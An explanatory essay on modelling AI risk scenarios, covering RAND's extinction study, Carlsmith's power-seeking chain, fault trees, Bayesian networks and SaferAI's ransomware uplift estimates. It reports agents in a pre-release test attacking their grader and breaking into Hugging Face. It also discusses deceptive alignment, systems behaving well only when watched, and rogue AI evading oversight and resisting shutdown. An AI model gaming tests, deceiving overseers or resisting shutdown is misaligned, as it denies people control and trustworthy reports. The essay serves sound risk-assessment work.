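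Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, pointed out that an ordinary botnet costs its operator little, while a swarm of agents needs models and computing power. A company that sells access to a model can monitor a swarm and cut it off. Attackers who use an open-source model avoid that control but have to pay for the computers. Lee's argument works well for swarms run by criminals, but a swarm like the one in July starts inside a developer that already pays for the computers. It would lose that computing power when the developer switches them off. To persist, it would need computing power somewhere else by then, and the scenario should state how it gets it.

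Sabin also notes that the July agents were taking part in a hacking test before release, with their safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous activity) turned off. This limits what we can infer from the incident about products on sale, but it is less reassuring about the danger Amodei describes, which could arise in such a test. IBTimes UK reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and that OpenAI detected unusual activity on its own side only on 19 July. A scenario could cite the developer's slow monitoring as the reason this defence fails. But the victim did notice, and OpenAI said that the attack had not affected customer data or the availability of Hugging Face's services, which is far short of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

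Greg Notch of the security firm Expel called the idea far-fetched and complained that anyone can invent such plots if they don't have to show how the plot would happen. His complaint about the missing steps is fair, but it doesn't show that no such steps exist.

It is harder to say what would refute the claim. Amodei wrote that a swarm "could be capable" of the takeover, and a capability can exist unused, so a year without a takeover would prove little. A better test would put the most capable agents of September 2027 into a closed imitation of many different networks, with defenders who respond, and measure how far the agents spread and whether they survive the loss of their original computers. If they failed badly, Amodei would have been wrong. Developers are well placed to run this test because they have the unreleased models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists risk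 assessment requirements among five principles for legislation.

### RAND's attempt to rule out extinction

For *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND researchers started with human extinction and looked for ways AI could cause it. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The researchers' hypothesis was that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it by describing one. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction. They asked whether an AI could cause that and set aside whether it would try.

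Nuclear war did not meet that standard. Even if an AI launched all of the world's warheads, about 12,000, the explosions could not reach everyone because people are too numerous and dispersed. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs did, and the fallout could not cover all usable farmland.

The team considered a pandemic a plausible way to cause extinction, though a difficult one. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, a pandemic would have to kill all but one person in every two million. The team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to deal with communities that had isolated themselves.

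Ordinary climate change also fell short, since people could move, to the poles if necessary. But some greenhouse gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise the production and evade international monitoring.

This is far more exact than Amodei's claim on several items. The harm has a unit and a size, and the target is everyone, including people in hiding. The team also lists four things the AI would need: an objective of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to carry on without human support. They concluded that it would fail if it lacked any of them. They also consider some defences. According to the Los Angeles Times,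 they found that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the command systems have strict safeguards. That could change if states let AI into the decision chain or if it gained unauthorised access.

Vermeer's account covers the rest of the checklist less fully. It only outlines the steps, which is sensible in a public article about mass death, and it gives no dates for the paths. Vermeer acknowledges a baseline risk when he remarks that people don't need AI's help to destroy themselves, but he doesn't estimate it. He names no signs of onset, although his call for better pandemic surveillance suggests where one might appear.

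A single scenario would refute the hypothesis, but the word "conclusively" makes it hard to tell whether one has. The team could not rule out two of its three paths, yet found neither of them certain to work, so sceptical and worried readers can disagree about whether the hypothesis survived. Examining three paths could not have proved the hypothesis either. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on such dangers, objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three.

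The objection in Breakthrough Journal is about access and resources. It says that RAND's AI can secretly take over industry to make greenhouse gases but not to make warheads. States guard bomb material much more closely than chemical plants, which may justify the difference. But Vermeer doesn't give a reason, and without one the nuclear finding shows only that today's arsenals are too small. A more consistent analysis would use the same assumption about how much industry the AI controls for every path, then vary it to see which findings change.

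The Observatory also disputes the choice of harm, because those who seize power seldom need to kill everyone. Its example is the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's 9 million, after which the country surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed. The example makes conquest look too easy, because a German army had already invaded the country. Still, the Observatory is right that RAND's three paths omit one in which people lose control first and die much later or not at all.

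### Loss of control and hidden aims

People have to infer an AI system's aim from its behaviour, whereas ransomware groups ask for what they want. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research see information about the incident. According to Platformer, they spent six days working out how and why the agents had coordinated the attack, and wrote a 91-page report.

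Different guesses about the agents' aim lead to different scenarios. If the agents attacked the grader to get a high score, a more capable swarm might break into more systems for the same purpose, but it would have little reason to maintain a botnet after the test. If training had instead given the agents a general tendency to acquire and keep access, a persistent botnet would be much less surprising. An attack on a grader fits either explanation, so anyone who builds a scenario on it should say which one they assume and what would distinguish them, such as whether agents continue after they have secured their score.

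For loss of control, the writer should describe the system's tendency as behaviour, stating what the system did, in how many runs, with which safeguards on, and whether it behaved the same way when it had no sign that anyone was watching. The writer should present any claim about what the system was trying to achieve as an inference from that behaviour.

RAND avoided this problem by asking only what an AI could do. The Observatory approves because once an AI is capable of taking control, either misalignment or a malicious person could lead it to do so. Looking only at capability is a reasonable way to decide whether a danger deserves attention, but it is less useful for deciding what to do about it. Better training might correct a system's own bad tendency, but it would not stop a thief from retraining a stolen copy.

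The AI's aim need not be hostile either. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, recounted in the Los Angeles Times, an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible eventually turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories. RAND's requirement that the AI adopt extinction as its objective excludes this path. Vermeer argues that even after society began to collapse, the AI would have to act further to cause full extinction. That is plausible for a plague, but an AI that covered all the land with factories would kill the last survivors without meaning to.

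Signs of onset also need more care, because the system may conceal what it is doing. If a scenario assumes perfect concealment, a lack of evidence can never count against it. A better scenario includes a sign that would be hard to conceal, such as a large unexplained use of computing power or, in RAND's greenhouse path, a rise in atmospheric greenhouse gas concentrations.

### Common defects

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes how a rogue AI could in theory evade oversight, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down, and could then develop weapons for malicious people or cripple infrastructure with a massive cyberattack. This is a fair summary of what many researchers fear, but almost every step in the scenario assumes that the AI succeeds without explaining how. Replacing "the AI" with "a rich and clever organisation" makes such gaps easier to see. "A rich and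 clever organisation evades oversight" plainly needs an explanation, and the same claim about an AI needs one too.

In other stories, the attacker makes one move after another and the defenders never respond. RAND's pandemic path is better in this respect because people isolate themselves, and this isolation is the main obstacle to extinction. A response can also add to the damage. For example, a firm that panics and shuts down its entire network may lose more business than the attackers would have cost it.

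Experienced people also describe harm without saying how large it would be. Jack Nelson, the head of security at the software company Ivanti, told Sabin that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions could create "meaningful disruption". That phrase could mean a slow afternoon or a week without electricity, and a company would prepare differently for each.

Finally, a scenario should give a date, because otherwise it can't be proved wrong, however many years pass without the predicted events. *AI 2027*, a story about the future of AI published in 2025, at least gives dates that people can compare with events. Amodei also gave a date, so in September 2027 people will be able to check whether any swarm has the ability he described, provided that someone has defined "taking over the internet" by then.

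## Connecting the steps of a scenario

Listing a scenario's steps in order does not show how they depend on each other. A step may be essential or one of several ways to reach the same point, and two defences may fail for separate reasons or for the same reason. These differences can change the scenario's estimated probability by a factor of five or more. Engineers use several kinds of diagram to record them.

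| Method | Where the analyst starts | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Event tree | One initial event | What could follow from it? |
| Fault tree | One unwanted outcome | Which combinations of causes would produce it? |
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | Each part of a system | How could this part fail, and what would happen then? |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | The people and programs in control | Which instruction would be dangerous to give, withhold or delay? |
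| Bayesian network | Variables that influence each other | How does learning one fact change the probability of the rest? |

### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with one event and splits at each defence, according to whether the defence works or fails. The ransomware example has four defences and, with AI assistance, 1,500 serious attempts a year. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the AI provider fails to stop 80% of them, which leaves 1,200. Staff fall for half of those, which leaves 600. Nobody acts on the alarm in half of the remaining cases, which leaves 300, and the backups fail in 30% of those. That makes 90 successful attacks, or 6% of the total:

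0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06

Each percentage applies only to the attempts that got past the earlier defences, so the 30% is the rate at which backups fail in firms that have already missed an intrusion. Those firms are probably less careful than average, and a modeller who took the figure from a survey of all firms would probably set it too low. In 210 cases, the attackers reach the backups but the firm restores its data, losing perhaps a day's business. The tree shows these cases separately, but the success rate does not, and the running example counts their loss as zero.

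In a fault tree, the analyst starts from the unwanted outcome and works back to its causes. An AND gate means all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. For example, a firm loses a week of business if attackers lock its data AND it cannot restore the data. It cannot restore the data if the attackers have reached the backups OR the restoration itself fails. If those two causes are independent and have probabilities of 20% and 12.5%, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.8 × 0.875), or 30%, the figure in the event tree. Touzet and colleagues note that engineers often combine the methods, using an event tree for the sequence and fault trees to explain why each defence fails. A bow-tie diagram joins the two around one critical event, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right.

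A fault tree also gives the smallest combinations of causes that are enough to produce the outcome, which engineers call minimal cut sets. The two in this example are locked data with compromised backups and locked data with a failed restoration. A firm that keeps an offline copy of its data has protected itself against compromised backups, but the restoration could still fail.

The choice of AND and OR gates in a fault tree can matter as much as the probabilities assigned to its branches. Touzet and colleagues illustrate a fault tree for AI with a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. It has four branches: AI produces convincing fakes AND human oversight misses them OR AI delivers the material to persuadable voters OR a platform's algorithms amplify it. This wording doesn't settle which branches belong together. If each branch has an independent 10% chance, the campaign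 succeeds 2.7% of the time when the fakes are necessary and any one of the other three is then enough. It succeeds 19.8% of the time when undetected fakes, targeted delivery and amplification are each enough alone. Written scenarios are often ambiguous in the same way, and a writer has to choose one reading to draw the gates.

Both kinds of tree require the analyst to know beforehand what can go wrong. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues point out that this is reasonable for engineered systems with well-understood parts, but much less so for language models, which work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide their errors. If a defence blocks one route, an AI system may also look for another, as a human attacker would, so the branch may not end there. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* compares the task to modelling a control system whose logic could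 rewrite itself during operation. These are good objections to using trees for the AI system's own behaviour, but they don't apply to the firm's backups, for which a fault tree still works well.

### Parts and control loops

In FMEA, an analyst goes through a system part by part. For the firm's alarm, the analyst would record the failure (it can ring without anyone reading it), the cause (a lack of night staff), the effect (attackers get several undisturbed hours) and a way to prevent it (a night service). An extended version ranks the failures by how severe they are, how often they occur and how hard they are to detect.

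Touzet and colleagues apply the method to training in which people rate an AI system's answers. They consider deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its makers' aims while pursuing others. In their example, this happens because training rewards answers that trick the reviewers. They rate its severity as catastrophic, its likelihood as low but above zero, and its chance of detection as extremely low. The entry is useful because it names a cause that researchers can study. But a likelihood that is "low but above zero" could be one in a hundred or one in a million, so the final ranking is largely a guess.

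It is also hard to say what counts as a part of a neural network. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each one fails, and combine the rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* argues that nobody can yet divide a neural network that way.

Harm can also occur when every part works. An analyst using STPA draws the controllers, the process they control, the instructions they send and the feedback they receive, and then looks for unsafe control actions. In the ransomware example, a manager can disconnect the firm's network. Failing to disconnect it during an attack is dangerous, but disconnecting it after a false alarm is also harmful because it stops business. The alarm, the manager and the switch may all work, but the firm may still lose a week of business because the warning doesn't reach the manager until morning.

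One advantage of STPA over FMEA for AI is that it covers staff, software and company rules together. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, an automated checker at an AI company approves a dangerous request that a user has disguised, and the human override comes too late. However, STPA lists dangerous situations without giving their probabilities, so a company can't use the list alone to decide which to deal with first. The method also relies on the analyst knowing what feedback the controllers get. If an AI system behaves well only when it detects a test, its controllers receive misleading feedback, and an analyst who hasn't considered this will draw a diagram that makes the controls look more reliable than they are.

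### Bayesian networks

In a Bayesian network, each node is a variable, such as "the backups fail", and each arrow runs from one variable to another that it influences. Each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it.

Suppose that one mid-sized firm in five neglects security. At those firms, a message filter fails half the time and so does a login check, while at the other firms neither ever fails. In the network, an arrow runs from "the firm neglects security" to each of the two barriers. Across all firms, each barrier fails 10% of the time. If the filter has failed, the firm must be one that neglects security, so the probability that the login check fails rises from 10% to 50%. The failure of one barrier is evidence about the other because they share a cause, even though neither affects the other. With more realistic figures the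 change would be smaller, but the calculation would be the same.

This ability to update is the main advantage for AI, because new test results and incidents arrive every month. The main weakness is that the network requires so many probabilities. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs 8 of them, and one with ten causes needs 1,024, most of which nobody has evidence for. Touzet and colleagues add that the arrows are also a strong assumption and hard to validate. The arrows cannot form a loop, so the modeller has to repeat the network for each period to represent attackers and defenders adapting to each other.

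### Two adaptations for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* replaces the parts of a machine with four "aspects": the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (such as internet access), and the areas of life it could affect. An assessor supposes that one aspect at a time reaches its highest plausible level while the others stay fixed, and considers what harm could result. The assessor then looks at aspects in pairs, since knowledge of software flaws is more dangerous in a system that can also reach other computers. The assessor considers harm from both incompetence and competence, where a system succeeds at something nobody should want. Standard tests mostly measure incompetence, but according to the paper, competence will probably cause the larger harms.

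Each path then has six elements, shown here with the ransomware example. The source is the system's skill at finding weaknesses in networks. The hazard that follows directly from it is that the system helps when it should refuse. The intermediate steps are the break-in and the locked data. A "propagation operator" describes how the harm spreads or grows, for instance when the group reuses a method that has worked. The last hazard before the harm is that the firm cannot operate, and the endpoint is the economic life of its owners and staff. The assessor traces paths forwards from the system and backwards from the harm to help find those that one direction alone would miss.

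For the likelihood, as Touzet and colleagues report, the framework suggests multiplying three probabilities and placing the result in a broad band:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

This is easy to follow but has two drawbacks. It fits misuse better than loss of control. In loss of control nobody misuses the system, so an assessor would have to replace the middle term with the system's own tendency to act. It also gives the total risk, so anyone who wants the uplift must still subtract the baseline.

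The framework is designed for breadth more than depth, on the view that answering the right question, even in a mediocre way, is often more useful than answering the wrong one well. Its categories overlap on purpose so that assessors are less likely to miss a hazard, but adding up the results could count the same harm twice.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) addresses a narrower problem, the thresholds that AI companies publish for dangerous cyber capabilities. Most of these are yes-or-no judgements and rely on words such as "meaningful" or "significant". The paper proposes dividing a threshold into measurable variables and connecting them in a Bayesian network. One variable might be the quality of the attack material that an AI model produces, with "expert-level" as one of its states, and others would cover the attackers and the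 defences. The network first gives a baseline estimate of the risk. When a new test shows that the AI model has improved, the modeller enters the result and sees how much closer the estimate has come to the threshold. The paper uses phishing as its case study.

Jackson and colleagues prefer this to a fault tree because the tree's fixed structure makes such updates difficult. They say that Bayesian networks can give meaningful results with scarce data, but concede that there may be too little data to support a complex one. Both can be true if the network is small, and they expect researchers to begin with small or medium-sized networks that answer narrow questions. They acknowledge that many practical networks allow each step only to succeed or fail, which would leave out the 210 firms that restored their data. Somebody also has to keep reviewing both the arrows and the numbers, because attackers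 find new routes.

An assessor could combine the two proposals by searching broadly with the aspects and then building a network only for the paths whose steps strongly affect each other. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* itself suggests Bayesian networks for such paths.

### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that loss of control over AI systems causes an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. It multiplies the probabilities of the steps leading to that outcome, each given the earlier ones. The systems it considers outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

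Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have come true. The last two columns follow from Carlsmith's figures by multiplication.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far | Chance of catastrophe once this step is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 9.9% |
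| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 24.7% |
| 4. Some of those in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 38% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

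Carlsmith gives reasons on both sides of most steps. Systems that plan may be less useful than people expect, which would remove the incentive in step 2. Carlsmith found step 3 hard to judge, because training that strongly penalises visible power-seeking might help a lot, but a system might also pretend to be better aligned than it is. Step 4 requires that people fail to respond adequately to earlier, smaller incidents, and Carlsmith expected a good number of these. Step 5 is far from automatic, because $1 trillion in damage is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of the end of human control.

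In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10% but published no new figures for the steps, so readers cannot tell what changed. Raising step 3 from 40% to 80% would double the total, and would be a major change of mind about how hard alignment is. Modest increases to five of the steps would also roughly double the total, since 75%, 92%, 46%, 75%, 46% and 95% multiply to 10.4%. Anyone deciding which research to fund would want to know which estimates changed.

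The inputs are also very uncertain. When Carlsmith used pessimistic and optimistic values for all the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The chain is more useful for locating a disagreement than for settling it. A reader who is certain that such systems will exist by 2070 can change step 1 to 100% and get 7.9%. Another who thinks training will easily remove power-seeking can change step 3 to 10% and get 1.3%. By comparing their values for each step, these two readers can see that they disagree about steps 1 and 3, which they could not see from their totals alone.

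A chain can also help organise research. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps Carlsmith's premises to a closely related set of claims, including the claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can look for evidence about claims like this now, long before they could observe anything about the final step.

### Why detail persuades

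In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, people read a description of Linda, an outspoken woman who as a student had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Most judged that she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. The first can't be more likely than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People apparently judged how well each option matched the description instead of how probable it was, and the added detail improved the match.

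They broke the rule that two things together are never more likely than either one alone. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* gives an example from Joe Biden's presidency. Biden's removal from office was one way for Kamala Harris to become the next president, so it could not be more likely than her becoming the next president by any route.

People can easily make the same mistake with AI scenarios. "Criminals with AI assistance halt a firm's business" is vague, while a story in which they get in through a supplier over a holiday weekend is easy to picture. Suppose that half of successful attacks come through a supplier and a fifth of those happen over a holiday weekend. The chance that an attempt succeeds is 6%, but the chance that it succeeds as the story describes is only 0.6%.

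A detailed story is less likely than the general outcome it leads to, but it can still be a good reason to raise an estimate of that outcome if it reveals a route the reader had overlooked.

### Barriers that fail together

The message filter and the login check in the earlier network each fail 10% of the time. Both fail 5% of the time, because the login check fails in half of the cases where the filter has failed. Multiplying the two 10% figures, as if the failures were independent, would give only 1%. The error grows with a third barrier that has the same weakness. All three would then fail together 2.5% of the time because of the shared cause, which is 25 times the 0.1% expected if the failures were independent.

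The individual failure rates of two barriers don't determine how often both fail together. If each fails 10% of the time, the joint rate can be anything from 0% to 10%. A modeller who knows the shared cause can add it to a Bayesian network. One who sees that failures go together but doesn't know why can use a copula, a function that describes how strongly several variables are linked but not whether one causes another. Touzet and colleagues suggest using copulas for correlated failures across several AI agents.

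This is a particular concern for developers who use one AI model to monitor another. If both models were trained on similar data, a disguised request that gets past one is more likely to get past the other. A monitor of the same kind may therefore help much less than you would expect from its failure rate alone, and a cruder safeguard that fails for different reasons may help more.

### The charge against long chains

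Carlsmith's steps allow for dependence, since each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Critics say that people are bad at estimating probabilities under that assumption. Yudkowsky calls the resulting error the "multiple stage fallacy". Kaufman (2016) quotes his criticism in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, where the example is a forecast that Donald Trump would have to get through a series of stages to win the Republican nomination. Six stages at 50% each give a combined probability of 1.6%, so this method makes almost anything look unlikely.

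Yudkowsky argues that people who imagine Trump winning the early stages change their view of him much less than people who see it happen, so they set the probabilities for the later stages too low. They also forget that there may be other ways to reach a stage that don't require every step on the list. Carlsmith also mentions the worry that people are reluctant to write down very high probabilities, so every extra step lowers the overall probability. Ten steps that each have a true probability of 98% give 82%, but a cautious person who writes 90% for each gets 35%.

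The reply is that the multiplication itself is correct. For three steps,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

This holds for any events, so the fault must lie in the estimates or in the choice of steps. Carlsmith adds that some outcomes do have many requirements, which a short argument may hide. Someone who estimates the outcome directly has biases too, so a possible bias in one method does not show that another is better. To test the effect of length, Carlsmith restated the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which give 4.6%. This is close to the original result, but it is weak evidence because Carlsmith was already used to the six steps and tried to keep the answers consistent.

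The last column of the table allows a better check. If AI systems have already sought power and caused a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts, Carlsmith's figures imply a 38% chance of existential catastrophe. A reader who accepted his figure for each step but would say 70% in that situation did not really take the earlier steps as given when judging the later ones. Using 70% instead raises the total from 5.1% to 9.5%. The check can also lower an estimate, for example if the reader imagines the situation in detail and decides that governments would have shut the systems down by then.

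### Paths left out

Like the man with the bulletproof vest, a reader who rules out one path has not dealt with the others. Five independent paths with a 2% chance each give a 9.6% chance that at least one occurs:

1 − 0.98⁵ = 0.096

If an AI system could cause a disaster through five paths, each with a 2% probability, the total probability of disaster depends on how the paths are related. It is 10% if no two of them can occur together, but only 2% if they all require the same rare condition and always occur together when it is met. A list of five paths may therefore be much less alarming than it looks if they all begin with the same unlikely escape from monitoring.

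The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that long lists of alternatives can make an outcome seem too likely, just as long chains can make it seem too unlikely. Suppose someone lists 50 independent paths to catastrophe and gives each a 1% chance because it is hard to rule out. The total chance of catastrophe is then about 39%. If the true chance of each path is 0.1%, the total should be about 5%. So a warning that relies on many possible paths needs evidence of how likely each one is, not just that it can't be ruled out.

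A model that leaves out some scenarios gives a lower bound, because adding a scenario that does not overlap with the others cannot lower the total probability. Carlsmith describes the 5% as a lower bound because people might build power-seeking systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that step 2 requires, or a system that falls short of the definition in step 1 might seek power anyway. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases, but this does not cover other kinds of catastrophe, such as people using AI to seize power.

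Calling a result a lower bound assumes that the estimates inside the model are not too high. If the true chance of step 3 is 10%, then 5% overestimates the risk from Carlsmith's own path, and may overestimate the whole risk too. Calling an uplift estimate a lower bound also assumes that the model leaves out nothing that would lower it. The $80 million in the ransomware example counts only how AI helps attackers. Including other crimes would raise the figure, but including how AI helps defenders would lower it, so it is not a lower bound on the net effect.

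### When more detail makes a model worse

Errors in a chain of probabilities multiply. If a modeller sets each of four probabilities 20% too high, the product is about twice what it should be, and with ten it is about six times what it should be. Errors in different directions partly cancel out, but a modeller who is generally too worried or too relaxed will tend to err in the same direction at every step. A long chain of guesses can therefore be less accurate than a single estimate based on a good record of similar events.

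Working out one path in detail also leaves less time to study others. A team that spends a year on the exact sequence of a break-in may never consider what happens if an employee sells the attackers a password. Its precise figure then covers only the first path, but readers may mistake it for the whole risk.

Splitting a step is useful when its parts have different evidence or different remedies. For example, "the backups fail" could mean that restoration doesn't work or that attackers can reach the backups. A firm can test the first by trying a restoration, but a security specialist would have to examine the second. Splitting "an employee falls for the message" into opening it, believing it and acting on it is much less useful unless somebody has data on each part or can intervene between them, because otherwise the modeller is replacing one guess with three.

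## Putting numbers into the model

Once a modeller has chosen the steps in a scenario, each step needs a number, and for AI there is seldom a record to take it from. In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a method for estimating these numbers in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The method has six stages: choose representative scenarios, build a model of each, estimate the baseline, choose indicators of what an AI system can do, use those indicators to estimate the uplift, and combine the estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

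One proposal is to give AI risk limits like those in aviation, where, under US rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies mostly set limits on capabilities instead, so they can't say how much a safeguard reduces the risk or whether the reduction is enough.

### Choosing and building the scenarios

The modellers describe each possible attack by its actor, its target and its vector (the type of attack). Their initial lists allow 560 combinations. They dropped those that make little sense, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence contractor, and favoured those that have happened often and in which they expected AI to matter. The nine that remained range from the diversion of a firm's payments by an amateur to the theft of missile designs by a leading state's best hackers.

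Choosing scenarios partly by precedent tends to leave out new kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues think this may be justified because they look only 12 months ahead, and new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over that period. The models are less reliable for estimating risk beyond those 12 months.

Each model multiplies four factors: the number of groups that attempt the attack, the number of attempts each group makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. Groups and attempts are separate factors because AI could increase one without the other, for example by attracting new criminals without making existing ones faster.

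To break down the chance of success, the cyber study uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network and moving through it. A tactic becomes a step in the model only if failing at it would defeat the whole attack. Experts estimate the chance of success at each step, given that the previous step succeeded, and these chances are multiplied to get the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Where a step has several routes, the modeller must also decide whether an attacker can try them all. If two independent routes each work half the time, an attacker who can try both succeeds 75% of the time, but one who has to choose succeeds only 50%.

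### A baseline and two indicators

For the baseline, the modellers collected figures from police, government agencies and security companies, mostly from the years before criminals used AI widely. Attackers publish little, victims often keep quiet, and failed attacks leave the least trace. The available figures can also change quickly. LockBit, a group that rents out ransomware, took an average of $53,000 per attack in the United States between 2020 and 2023. According to the figures Murray and colleagues collected, the average payment to its partners was about $30,000 in 2024, the year police disrupted the group, and about $5,000 in 2025. A modeller who uses the ransom from the wrong year could be wrong by a factor of ten before estimating the effect of AI.

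Each baseline had one specialist reviewer. To test these reviews, the modellers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This suggests that he checked the numbers carefully, but a planted error is easier to catch than a mistaken belief that most specialists share.

A key risk indicator is something measurable that modellers use to estimate a quantity in a risk model. Here the indicators are benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for AI systems. The modellers wanted benchmarks with realistic tasks, a fixed method of scoring and room for AI systems to improve. They considered two dozen and kept two. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, with difficulty measured by the time the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid people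 to find. Neither tests persuasion or bargaining, which matter in phishing and ransom demands. A separate problem is that benchmarks may not measure real ability at all.

The modellers also have to convert a score into a level of capability. They rank the tasks from easiest to hardest and treat an AI system as able to do everything up to some point in the ranking, but real results are untidier than that. The best system for which they had BountyBench results had solved five tasks, which stood 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in a ranking of 47. They added these ranks to get 113, and then counted up from the easiest task until the next rank would have taken the sum past 113:

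1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105

They therefore treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although it had failed 12 of those 14 and solved three much harder ones.

### Asking the experts

No data connect a benchmark score to the number of firms that criminals will attack, so somebody has to estimate the relationship. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss them as a group and then estimate again. The study covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and mid-sized firms.

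For each factor, the experts assumed that a given benchmark task was the hardest an AI system could reliably solve, and that criminals had full access to that system. They then gave their best guess for the factor, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. With ten factors and five levels of capability, each expert had 50 questions to answer per round. Between rounds, they met online for a discussion led by superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions). Work on one such model can take an expert a month part-time.

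The experts' reasons are useful even to a reader who distrusts their figures. Some expected AI to bring in new criminal groups. Others replied that skill is not the main obstacle, because a newcomer also needs money and a reputation. LockBit, for example, had asked its partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts disagreed strongly about the ransom negotiation, since a system that is excellent at code may be no better at bargaining.

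The answers also show that the task was hard. One expert gave a value a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of capability. The modellers also checked whether each expert reported more uncertainty when their estimates were far from the group's average, as one might hope. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so the width of the range was much more informative for some experts than for others.

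Nine models needed thousands of estimates, far more than nine people could supply, so the modellers used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional profiles, such as a network defender and a malware analyst, and asked it similar questions. One human expert then checked all the answers for implausible values.

### Combining the estimates

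The ransomware example needs finer figures before anyone can apply this method to it, because the earlier ones did not separate groups from attempts. These replace them and are just as illustrative:

| | Baseline | With AI assistance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 130 | 1.3 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Share that succeed | 2% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million | 1 |
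| Expected damage per year | $40 million | $117 million | 2.9 |

Because the factors multiply, their ratios do too:

1.3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.925

The three changes together almost triple the damage, though each looks modest. AI adds $77 million a year, close to the $80 million in the earlier figures, where the damage rose by a factor of only 1.8. Asking for both the ratio and the difference is useful, since either alone can mislead.

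All the figures for AI are guesses, so a modeller should replace them with ranges. Suppose that each factor has a 25% chance of taking its low value, a 50% chance of the middle one and a 25% chance of the high one:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 130 | 180 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Share that succeed | 2% | 3% | 5% |

The low values are the baseline, where AI makes no difference. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer randomly picks a value for each factor according to these chances and multiplies the values together. It repeats this thousands of times and records how often each result occurs. This example has only 27 combinations, so we can work out the answer exactly.

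The median is still $117 million, and half of the results lie between $90 million and $180 million. The mean is higher, at $143 million, because the high values are further from the middle than the low ones and multiplication widens that gap. The lowest and highest results are $40 million and $450 million, each with a 1 in 64 chance.

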